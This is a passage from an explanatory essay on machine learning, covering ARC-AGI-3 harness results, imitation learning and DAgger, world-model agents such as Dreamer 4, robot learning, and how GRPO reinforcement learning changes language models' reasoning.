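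The count also leaves out the text and practice that went into training Astra and a tester's decades of handling objects, which a later section compares. But training on similar games matters here, because a company could generate millions of games in the benchmark's style and train a model on them before it meets the private games. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the foundation's two earlier benchmarks. For example, when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly treated the number 3 as green, although the prompt had not mentioned any colours.

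Outsiders can't easily tell how much such practice helped Astra. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release score at most 30% with the basic harness. That fits the suspicion that later models were trained on similar games, but they are also better at most other tasks.

### Memory, programs and perception

The two harnesses can be compared directly because the model and the games are the same. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it had only its own notes, and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, where it kept its earlier reasoning. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, even with no reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. A player who forgets why she believes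 something has to work it out or test it again. For Astra, that seems to have been a bigger handicap than having little time to think on each turn.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because what a player remembers also matters. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes the model write its understanding of a game as a working program. Before acting, the model runs this program on every move it has made so far and corrects any wrong predictions. It then uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that reaches its goal. It plays these moves one by one, and the harness stops it as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

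On the 25 public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary programming harness, where it could already keep notes and run code. With Schema, it scored 99.2% and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The foundation warns that public games are not a valid measure of progress because designers can tune a system to them, but comparing the same model in two harnesses is still informative.

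To find out which part of Schema mattered most, the researchers removed one part at a time and had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, play the ten longest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| With notes in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
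| Without stopping at the first wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Each part helps, and the reasoning parts save many actions. On one level, the model needed 65 actions when it could search for a plan and 233 when it had to work out the route without search, even though its rules had correctly predicted every earlier move in both cases.

The largest loss, however, came from not stopping after a wrong prediction, because the model kept reasoning from a rule that a trial had contradicted. In one game, it assumed that it could refuel at the same station twice. The first wrong prediction should have corrected this, but without the automatic stop the model took 42 more actions and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions in this version came after a prediction had failed.

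Banwait argues instead that perception matters more than planning. A model often receives the screen as 4,096 numbers and has to work out the shapes and walls that a person simply sees. When he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. When he gave it a picture and a description of the layout, it completed the level in 12 actions.

The idea is plausible, since people also did badly when Dubey and colleagues made the screen hard to interpret. But Banwait has little evidence for it. He ran that test once, on one easy level. His description scored 25 out of 28 on a checklist of what a model should notice in two opening screens, compared with 3 for an earlier text version, but the grading was not blind. When his system played all the public games, it scored 63.5% with the description and 59.4% without it, in one run each. That difference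 is much too small to show that perception decides the result.

The foundation takes the opposite view, pointing out that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a specially built harness while still receiving the grid in the same format. This does not settle the matter either, because the harness let the model write code to process what it had seen, which could also have helped with perception.

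Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema on DiG-bench, which is a better test because it has no pictures. In these text games, the player sees only short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and has to discover the hidden rule. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it, and it lost 34 lives instead of 96. Writing and testing explicit rules therefore helps even when there is very little to perceive. At maximum effort, Astra won all 21 games with Schema and 19 without it. The gap was smaller perhaps because Astra does some of this checking unprompted when it has more time.

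Another of Banwait's results shows a limit of perception. His software reconstructed the grid perfectly from a single screen in 23 games that he had not used to design it. But in the games played with arrow keys, it identified the player's figure in only 6 of 14. A program can compute which shapes match, but it lacks the information to tell which shape will move when somebody presses the left arrow. The quickest way to find out is to press it.

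### Fixed rules and certain answers

In ARC-AGI-3, a player can usually learn what an action does by trying it once, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who has seen a block open a door once can rely on it. The basketball player, by contrast, needed hundreds of shots to tell the effect of her new grip from luck. The games don't measure how well a player handles that kind of noise. Revising the rules after every wrong prediction works well in these games, but a system that did so with noisy results would keep revising correct rules.

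Every level also has an end point that a designer chose and at least two people have reached, and the game shows the player when she gets there. Someone trying to develop a better battery has no guarantee that a solution exists. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so players aren't penalized for thinking slowly and need no manual skill. ARC Prize accepts that the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

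Larger games remove some of these limits. MazeBench, which Zeng and colleagues also used, is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to find. With Schema, Astra collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and used about 66,000 actions on average. Early on, Astra had learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Some 25,000 actions later, it came to an unfamiliar room full of ice, planned a 38-move route to a gem and followed it without any wrong predictions. Nobody could plan that far ahead on a real icy road, because the grip changes from one metre to the next.

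## Machines that learn from demonstrations, real practice and simulated practice

Often the simplest way to teach a machine a skill is to have it copy someone who already has the skill. Engineers record what a person sees and does at each moment, then train a program to predict her actions from what she saw. This is called *imitation learning*. It works much like pretraining, except that the program predicts actions instead of words, and it involves no trial and error by the program itself. For example, a program learning to steer a kart in a racing game gets thousands of pictures of the screen, each paired with the position of the player's joystick.

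### How small errors grow

When the program drives, it can steer slightly too far to the left and end up closer to the edge than the player ever went, so no recording shows how to get back. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from the situations in the recordings. The learner driver in the passenger seat had the same problem with skids, because she rarely saw one.

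Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, the penalty for each step is at most 1, and the copier chooses a different action from the teacher with probability ε in the situations that the teacher meets. The copier's total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by up to εT². The bound grows with the square of T because the copier has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil every step that follows.

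If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the copier agrees with its teacher 99% of the time, but the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 wrong steps. That is every step, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even a copier that gets every step wrong after its first mistake will get only about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the learner act and then correcting it. Their method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), first trains a program to copy recordings of a teacher driving. The program then drives, and the teacher indicates what she would have done in each situation it encounters. The researchers add her answers to the recordings, retrain the program on all the data, and repeat.

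The extra cost is then about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If she can correct a mistake immediately, u is 1, and the same numbers give 0.01 × 100 = 1 instead of 100. If a mistake loses five steps, u is 5 and so is the extra cost. But if a mistake is fatal, such as driving off a cliff at the start of a long race, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

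The two formulas also define ε differently. For pure copying, ε is the error rate in the situations the teacher encounters, and for DAgger it is the error rate in the situations the learner encounters. The learner gets into a wider variety of situations, so DAgger's ε may well be higher.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A program that only copied a human expert did not improve with more of the expert's laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the program almost never fell off after five one-lap rounds of correction, and never after fifteen.

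They also tried Super Mario Bros., with a teacher that was a planning program able to read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each button would do. The pure copier often got stuck against obstacles, because the teacher always jumped from further back and so never demonstrated what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but then the teacher's corrections showed it how to get out. The teacher's knowledge came from computation, but the learner's own trials were needed to reveal which parts of that knowledge it lacked.

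*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no method can keep the learner's error from growing with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the teacher. This fits the example of the cliff. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that changing how training scores errors may remove the harmful effect of length when the learner chooses from a short list of actions, such as which key to press.

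A joystick or a robot arm can be wrong by any amount, though, and the damage can then be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in settings that look harmless. If every step enlarges a deviation by a tenth, for example, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. To limit this growth, robot engineers commonly add small disturbances to the demonstrations, so that the recordings contain some recoveries, or make the robot commit to several actions at a time.

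### Practice inside known rules

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without copying other players. It started with the rules and an untrained neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.

Before each move, AlphaZero uses the rules to search through where various moves would lead. It mostly explores lines that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search. This usually produces a better move than the network's initial top-rated move. AlphaZero plays the move, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

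Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results. A better network makes the next search better, and this cycle repeats over tens of millions of games. The network is therefore still copying a teacher, its own search. AlphaZero avoids the kart's problem because the search can produce a move in any position the network gets into.

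AlphaZero needs no real trials because the rules completely define the game it has to master, so a simulation that follows them has no inaccuracies. Like the chess player who practises at home, it lacked computation rather than facts. Strictly speaking, all its training is therefore pure reasoning, even though it learns by trial and error.

### Learning the rules first

A robot has no rule book, and neither does a program faced with an unfamiliar video game. MuZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaZero, learns to predict what its moves will do and then searches inside its own predictions. Systems that learn a world model usually go through a cycle:

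1. The program acts in the real setting for a while and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. Training teaches the world model to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action.
3. The program practises inside the world model, which answers each action with a prediction.
4. The program acts in the real setting again with its improved policy and adds the new recordings to the old ones.

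The last step matters because a better policy reaches new situations, where the model's predictions may be wrong. Without it, the program may learn tricks that work only inside the model, like someone who practised for ice on a simulator with too much grip. Errors compound here too, since each predicted step starts from the previous prediction, so programs often predict only a short way ahead. Astra's home-made simulators for ARC-AGI-3 had less of this problem, because the rules were fixed and could be coded exactly.

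Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe one of the most sample-efficient programs of this kind. Before acting, it tries out a handful of actions in its world model, dropping the weaker ones as it goes. In tasks where an action can take any value, such as moving a simulated leg, it draws some of these actions from its current policy and some from a wider range, so that it also considers moves it would not normally make. In these tasks it needs 32 imagined situations per decision, against 9,216 for a rival method with similar scores.

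It also goes back over old recordings and uses its latest model to estimate how promising each situation was. Early in training, when the model is still poor, these estimates would do more harm than good, so the program relies more on rewards it actually received.

A standard test of sample efficiency uses 26 Atari games and allows 100,000 decisions on each, which is about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores, such as more than 7 on Asterix, raise the mean.

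Some of EfficientZero V2's failures were just as extreme. In Private Eye, where a detective has to find clues scattered over a large map, it scored 100 and the human about 69,600. In Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road, it scored 0 and the human 29.6.

Both games rarely give rewards, so a first success takes a long time. A world model probably cannot shorten this wait much. If the recordings contain no reward, the model learns to predict none anywhere, and practising inside it will not reveal where the reward is. A person who sees a chicken beside a road can probably guess what to try. Luck may also matter, since the previous version of EfficientZero scored 21.8 on Freeway.

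### Diamonds from other people's play

Minecraft is a much larger game, in which players dig up materials and build things from them. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, then find iron, smelt it and make an iron pickaxe. Getting a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human recordings or a planned series of easier tasks. It alternated between playing the game and practising inside a learned world model. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play. Its controls were simplified so that it could make tools with a single command instead of dragging items around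 a menu.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, then trained a program, Dreamer 4, that did not play the actual game until they tested it. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players. The recordings contained video, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as mining iron. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to copy the players and predict the rewards that the researchers derived from the log. Finally, it practised inside its world model, starting from situations in the recordings, with a penalty for straying too far from what the players would have done.

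They gave each program 1,000 attempts of an hour each, always in a new world and starting with nothing.

| Program | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier copier, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Copying, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Copying, starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
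| The same, plus practice inside the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because only the simulated practice differs. The practice made almost no difference to success with the stone pickaxe, but raised success with the iron one from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time for a successful iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to about 13. The diamonds are weaker evidence, because they came in only seven of the 1,000 attempts. Practice probably helped most on the later stages because a system that only copies has had more time by then to drift from what its teachers did, whereas in the world model Dreamer 4 could make its own mistakes and see their likely results.

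The researchers also gave it an ordered list of subtasks, from ten logs to diamonds, and told it which one to work on next. The copiers in the middle three rows had the same kind of guidance, but OpenAI's did not. A version of the fourth copier that was not told its current subtask made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of attempts. Being told what to do next therefore mattered even more than the simulated practice.

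A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 small tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The earlier model would add large structures that the player had never built. But Dreamer 4's model can take in only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change for no reason.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how much of this knowledge required seeing the players' actions. They gave a model all the video, but included the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how closely its predictions matched real video, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that a model got from seeing all the actions. So a machine can learn most of how this world behaves by watching, and needs relatively few examples to connect what it sees with the controls. The experiment with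 the carried kitten suggested a stronger need for action, but that kitten, unlike the model, had no labelled record of the steps the other kitten took.

### Robots

Real trials with robots are slow, things break, and somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. Wang and colleagues mention a controller for turning objects over in a robot hand that needed nearly 100 million interactions. At ten per second, that would take almost four months without a break.

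A world model can greatly reduce this for simple movements. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn with an earlier Dreamer program, without demonstrations or a simulator. After about an hour it could roll over, stand up and walk. They then started pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to stay on its feet or get up again quickly.

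For finer work, engineers usually begin with demonstrations. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*, Jianlan Luo and colleagues (2025) taught robot arms tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's circuit board. A person first demonstrated each task a few dozen times by remote control. The robot then practised by reinforcement learning, and the person took over briefly when it got stuck. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, after which the robots succeeded almost every time. Robots that had only learned to imitate people succeeded about half as often and were slower.

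This goes further than DAgger, since a robot trained by reward can find a better way of doing the task than its teacher's. But each robot practised only one task in one place, with people there to intervene. Their demonstrations and corrections count as part of the robot's experience, along with its own hours of practice.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence tried a similar approach with a much more general model in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA is a model that turns pictures and instructions into robot movements. After learning from demonstrations, the model practised tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, with some human corrections. In the company's own tests, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours in a day.

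A simulator can take over much of the practice if it is accurate enough, or varied enough. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which the hand's controller practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Nobody knew exactly how slippery the real cube was or how the real fingers would respond, so the researchers kept changing the simulated friction, sizes and weights, over wider and wider ranges. The controller had to learn to adjust to each simulated hand and cube, and it could then adjust to the real ones in the same way.

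The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when it needed 15 turns of a face, and in 20% when the scramble was as hard as possible. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, since this follows from the rules of the cube, and the practice was for the finger movements. The simulator still contained facts that engineers had learned from real hands and objects, and where they were unsure, they compensated with more simulated trials.

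Dreamer 4's method of learning from recordings has not yet passed a comparable test. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on 180 hours of robot video, and people could then control a simulated robot arm within the model to pick up objects or move a towel. The researchers did not train a controller inside that model or try one on a real robot.

### Whether imagined trials count as experience

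EfficientZero V2's two hours of play don't include anything it simulated in its world model. A post on the discussion site LessWrong about why machines seem to learn so much less efficiently than people uses EfficientZero V2 and the Dreamer programs to argue that the gap is smaller than it looks. It argues that a program with a learned world model can learn a lot from a little real experience, but needs more computation to do so.

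Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post had criticised, objected to this way of counting. He pointed out that AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. He would find it interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns.

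He adds that a person who plays chess in her head pays little attention to anything else, so her imagined games take up time she could have spent observing. A computer can play such games in addition to observing. He therefore accepts the smaller count for an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but thinks it is largely irrelevant when comparing people with machines.

Another commenter asked whether most human simulation might be unconscious and much faster than real life. If so, people would also have a huge number of imagined trials that nobody counts. Byrnes replied that he does not find this plausible, but did not explain why. There is some evidence of fast replay in animals. When a rat rests after running a maze, cells in its brain can fire again in the same order as during the run, but many times faster. However, replaying a familiar route is quite different from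 trying out millions of new ones.

Simple arithmetic supports Byrnes, at least for conscious practice. At one minute per game, 40 million games would take a person 76 years without sleep. Strong chess players need far fewer games, real and imagined, so AlphaZero's method must differ from theirs in some important way. For a robot that might break its arm, however, the number of real trials matters more than the number of imagined ones, because imagined falls do no damage.

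Even the number of real trials can be misleading. AlphaZero and Dreamer 4 both trained without any real trials of their own, but AlphaZero started with complete and correct rules, while Dreamer 4 needed 2,541 hours of other people's trials to learn an imperfect version of its game's rules.

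## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from human play before it practised, and language models learn in the same order. After pretraining, they practise by reinforcement learning on their own answers. This has made them much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything new or only makes them more reliable at things they could already sometimes do.

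### Eight attempts at one question

This training is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. In programming, it runs the model's code on test cases. Either way, the model gets only an outcome reward.

A common way to turn these rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and later used it to train their R1 model. One round goes like this:

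1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that every token in the above-average answers becomes a little more likely, and every token in the below-average answers a little less likely.
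5. The adjusted model goes on to other questions.

The size of the push in step 4 depends on a number called the *advantage*. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, it is

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

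Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training encourages pointless detours in a correct solution and discourages the good lines in a solution that went wrong only in its last line. These errors in training partly cancel over many answers, because helpful steps turn up more often in correct solutions.

If all eight answers are wrong, every score is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if all eight are correct. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck therefore set such groups aside and adjust the model only once they have collected enough useful answers.

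Most groups of attempts at a hard question are useless for training. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. In a batch of 128 such questions (1,024 attempts), one group on average will contain a success, and the model will learn nothing from the other 127.

### What a model can do in 256 attempts

If training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, perhaps it adds no new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each question. They measured *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts.

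If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving the question within 256 attempts. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often k attempts drawn from those n would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

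where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics questions and tested it on 821 others.

| Steps of GRPO training | Training questions, 1 attempt | Training questions, 256 attempts | New questions, 1 attempt | New questions, 256 attempts |
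|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new questions, training nearly tripled the model's success rate with one attempt but slightly reduced the share of questions it could solve within 256 attempts. One likely reason is that a model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so when training makes an approach that usually works more likely, it makes other approaches less likely, including some that would have solved a few unusual questions.

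The results were much the same with other models, in programming and in questions about pictures. On a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Code is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

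They conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can do, which is a little too strong. When they compared six training methods on the new questions, three of the trained models beat the base model at 256 attempts, by up to 0.6 points. The models were also fairly small and the training short, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger runs at the leading companies.

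A model that gets a question right once in 100 attempts doesn't have a skill, if skill means getting a result reliably. A user who can't check its answers gets a wrong one 99 times out of 100. Even if reinforcement learning only turns rare successes into regular ones, it does most of what practice does for a darts player, who could also hit the triple ring occasionally on her first day.

Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, a form of learning by being told in which a model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger model. The method requires a stronger model to exist already, but it raised the share of questions solved at every number of attempts, so the smaller model gained approaches it had not shown before.

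### Similar gains without any training

If training mostly raises the probability of answers that were already likely, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

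Nobody can do this calculation for every possible answer, so the program approximates it. It has the model write part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then tends to keep whichever version the model gives the higher probability. It does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, so the model writes about nine times as much text as it would for a single answer.

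The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question. The GRPO version had practised on mathematics only.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Favouring likely tokens at each step | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Their method produced 87% of GRPO's gain in mathematics. Favouring likely tokens, which takes no extra computation, produced two thirds of it. Neither method gives the model any feedback, so the gains come from pure reasoning. On questions like these, the base model mainly lacked a good way to choose among the solutions it could already generate.

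Earlier in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, which is hard to explain if the models were learning mathematics from the rewards. Results from Qwen models may therefore not hold for other model families.

### Practice at the edge of what a model can do

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text went into the Qwen models, so it is hard to say whether an ability is new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models from scratch on artificial word problems, such as ones about animals in zoos. After pretraining on problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, the models could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20.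 An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

Zhang and colleagues then trained copies by GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training improved the models' success with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised success within 128 attempts on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training directly on very long problems was much less effective.

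The base-model barrier theorem had left open whether practice on easier questions could make hard ones reachable before the learner had solved any hard ones. In this experiment, such practice did, but the long problems required the same operations as the shorter ones, only more of them.

Pretraining still had to supply the basics. In another experiment, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school. Reinforcement learning could extend the models' ability to the second setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

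They also divided a fixed amount of computing between showing the models worked solutions and letting them practise. The best mix was mostly worked solutions for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and mostly practice for the longest problems. This resembles the findings with human students, where beginners gained most from worked examples and more experienced learners did better with less help.

### Combining old skills

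Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones. They first taught a model to carry out individual functions, but never to apply one function to the result of another. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to do that. They also found that the ability carried over to a different task, as long as the model already had that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next token of the same material, instead of having it learn by trial and error, did not have this effect.

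*OMEGA* (2025) reports much less success. Its models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often scored over 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Their success rate usually stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of approach.

This conflict probably arises mostly because Yuan and colleagues let their model practise combinations, whereas the models in *OMEGA* practised only the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, because practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills was often not enough for the combined tasks. The pigeons that pushed a box under a banana did better in this respect, since nobody had trained them on the combination.

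Combining steps is also different from finding a new approach. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model arithmetic in a number system with scrambled symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result from the starting number, and in others the starting number from the result. Working forwards suited one type of problem and working backwards suited the other.

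Models shown only one method levelled off at about 50–60% correct on longer problems, however much they practised. At first, a model shown both methods chose between them at random. After reinforcement learning, it matched the method to the problem and got at least 95% right. None of the models shown only one method developed the other.

### Predicting which case applies

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements for predicting what reinforcement learning will do to a language model. The first is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution. The second is how well it carries out each step when told which step to take.

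If a model can usually do the individual steps and complete the whole task, Qu expects training to make it more reliable without adding much. If it can do the steps but rarely completes the task, training may teach it to combine them, as long as it sometimes succeeds by chance. If it can't do the steps either, it should learn those first.

Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, 47120 becomes 71204 and then 01204. The problems required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. All the models in the table had already learned both operations almost perfectly, and some had also seen 100 or 300 worked examples combining them. The figures are for one attempt, before and after GRPO.

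| Examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the first row, no model solved any test problem in 64 attempts before GRPO, and only Gemma improved with training. Qu went back to Gemma's training questions and found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

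The second measurement was less useful. Some other models had never practised the adding operation separately and almost always got it wrong when asked for it alone. After 300 examples of combinations, they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and GRPO then raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments, which used only very small models and a toy task, don't yet show that measuring the steps improves the prediction. They do support the 1/α rule from the theory of waiting times, since the models improved only when they sometimes succeeded during training.

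### Trying unlikely answers

When AlphaZero practised Go against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so it could learn a lot from the results. A language model instead faces questions of fixed difficulty. It also chooses from perhaps 100,000 possible tokens at each step, compared with a few hundred moves in Go. Yue and colleagues describe the model's prior knowledge as both a help and a hindrance. The model would write nonsense and never earn a reward without this knowledge, but it also rarely tries anything unusual enough to count as a new method because of it.

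The simplest remedy is to sample more answers to each question during training. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, the trained model solved slightly more questions when given many attempts, but the base model still did better. Making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly also helped only a little.

He, Fried and Welleck changed the reward instead. In their theorem-proving experiments, GRPO tended to reinforce correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce and do little to reinforce rare ones. They therefore gave extra reward to correct proofs that the model was unlikely to produce, and the trained model proved more theorems when allowed many attempts. Such a bonus can't help with a question that the model never gets right, because there is no correct answer to reward.

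Another option, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, is to train the model on questions it usually fails but sometimes solves, and to update the selection as it improves.

If no question is at the right level, a teacher can make a hard one easier by supplying the beginning of a solution. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On its own, it completes the proof once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it is given the first nine steps, it succeeds half the time. Once it has mastered the last step, the teacher can supply eight steps, then seven, and so on, and the model still succeeds about half the time at each new stage. The first success at each of the ten stages takes about two attempts, or about 20 in total, though mastering each step would take more practice. This method works only if someone already has a solution.

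### Learning within one session

GRPO changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine all its later answers. A model can also learn from the text it is given, without changing its weights. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar programming language, the model can use the language straight away, but in a new conversation it will have lost what it learned unless someone supplies the manual again. Astra also learned this way when it worked out the rules of a new game and wrote them in its notes.

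A model can learn very quickly within a session. Suppose the new language counts the items in a list from 1, while most languages count from 0. After reading one sentence about this in the manual, the model can adjust every list it writes. With GRPO, it would have to count from 1 by chance and pass the tests often enough for training to establish the habit. A failed test would show only that something in the program was wrong.

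Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It reported in 2024 that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested which parts of such a book helped. They found that almost all the benefit came from the translated examples and very little from the explanations of grammar. So even when a model learns from a book, it may learn mostly from examples of use.

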